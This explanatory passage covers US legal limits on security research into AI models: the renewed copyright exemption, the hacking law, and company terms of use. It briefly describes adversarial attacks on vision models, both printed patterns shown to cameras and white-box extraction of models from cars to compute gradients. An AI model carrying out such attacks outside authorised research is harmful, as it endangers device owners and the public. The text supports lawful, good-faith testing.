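US copyright law generally forbids people to break digital locks on software, even on a device they own. An exemption lets them do so for good-faith security research, and the Librarian of Congress renewed it in October 2024 for three years. Researchers must have acquired the device lawfully and must do the work in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public.

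A researcher who holds a printed pattern in front of their own camera doesn't bypass any access controls, so they don't need the exemption. It matters for a white-box attack, in which the researcher first extracts the model from the camera or car to compute gradients. The exemption covers the testing of a "security flaw or vulnerability", but it is unclear whether an adversarial weakness counts as one. A researcher could reduce the doubt by studying a face lock or an intruder alarm, where an error by the model defeats a security function.

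The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Extracting a car's software may be easier to challenge under the Act than showing the car a sign, which is hard to describe as access. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. This is why the promises from Tesla and General Motors cover both laws.

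For someone who tests an AI assistant through its website, the risk that the company will close their account for breaking its terms of use is a bigger obstacle than either law. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, partly because it attributed the obstacles to such platform controls rather than to the ban. Researchers who want to keep their accounts still depend on each company's permission.
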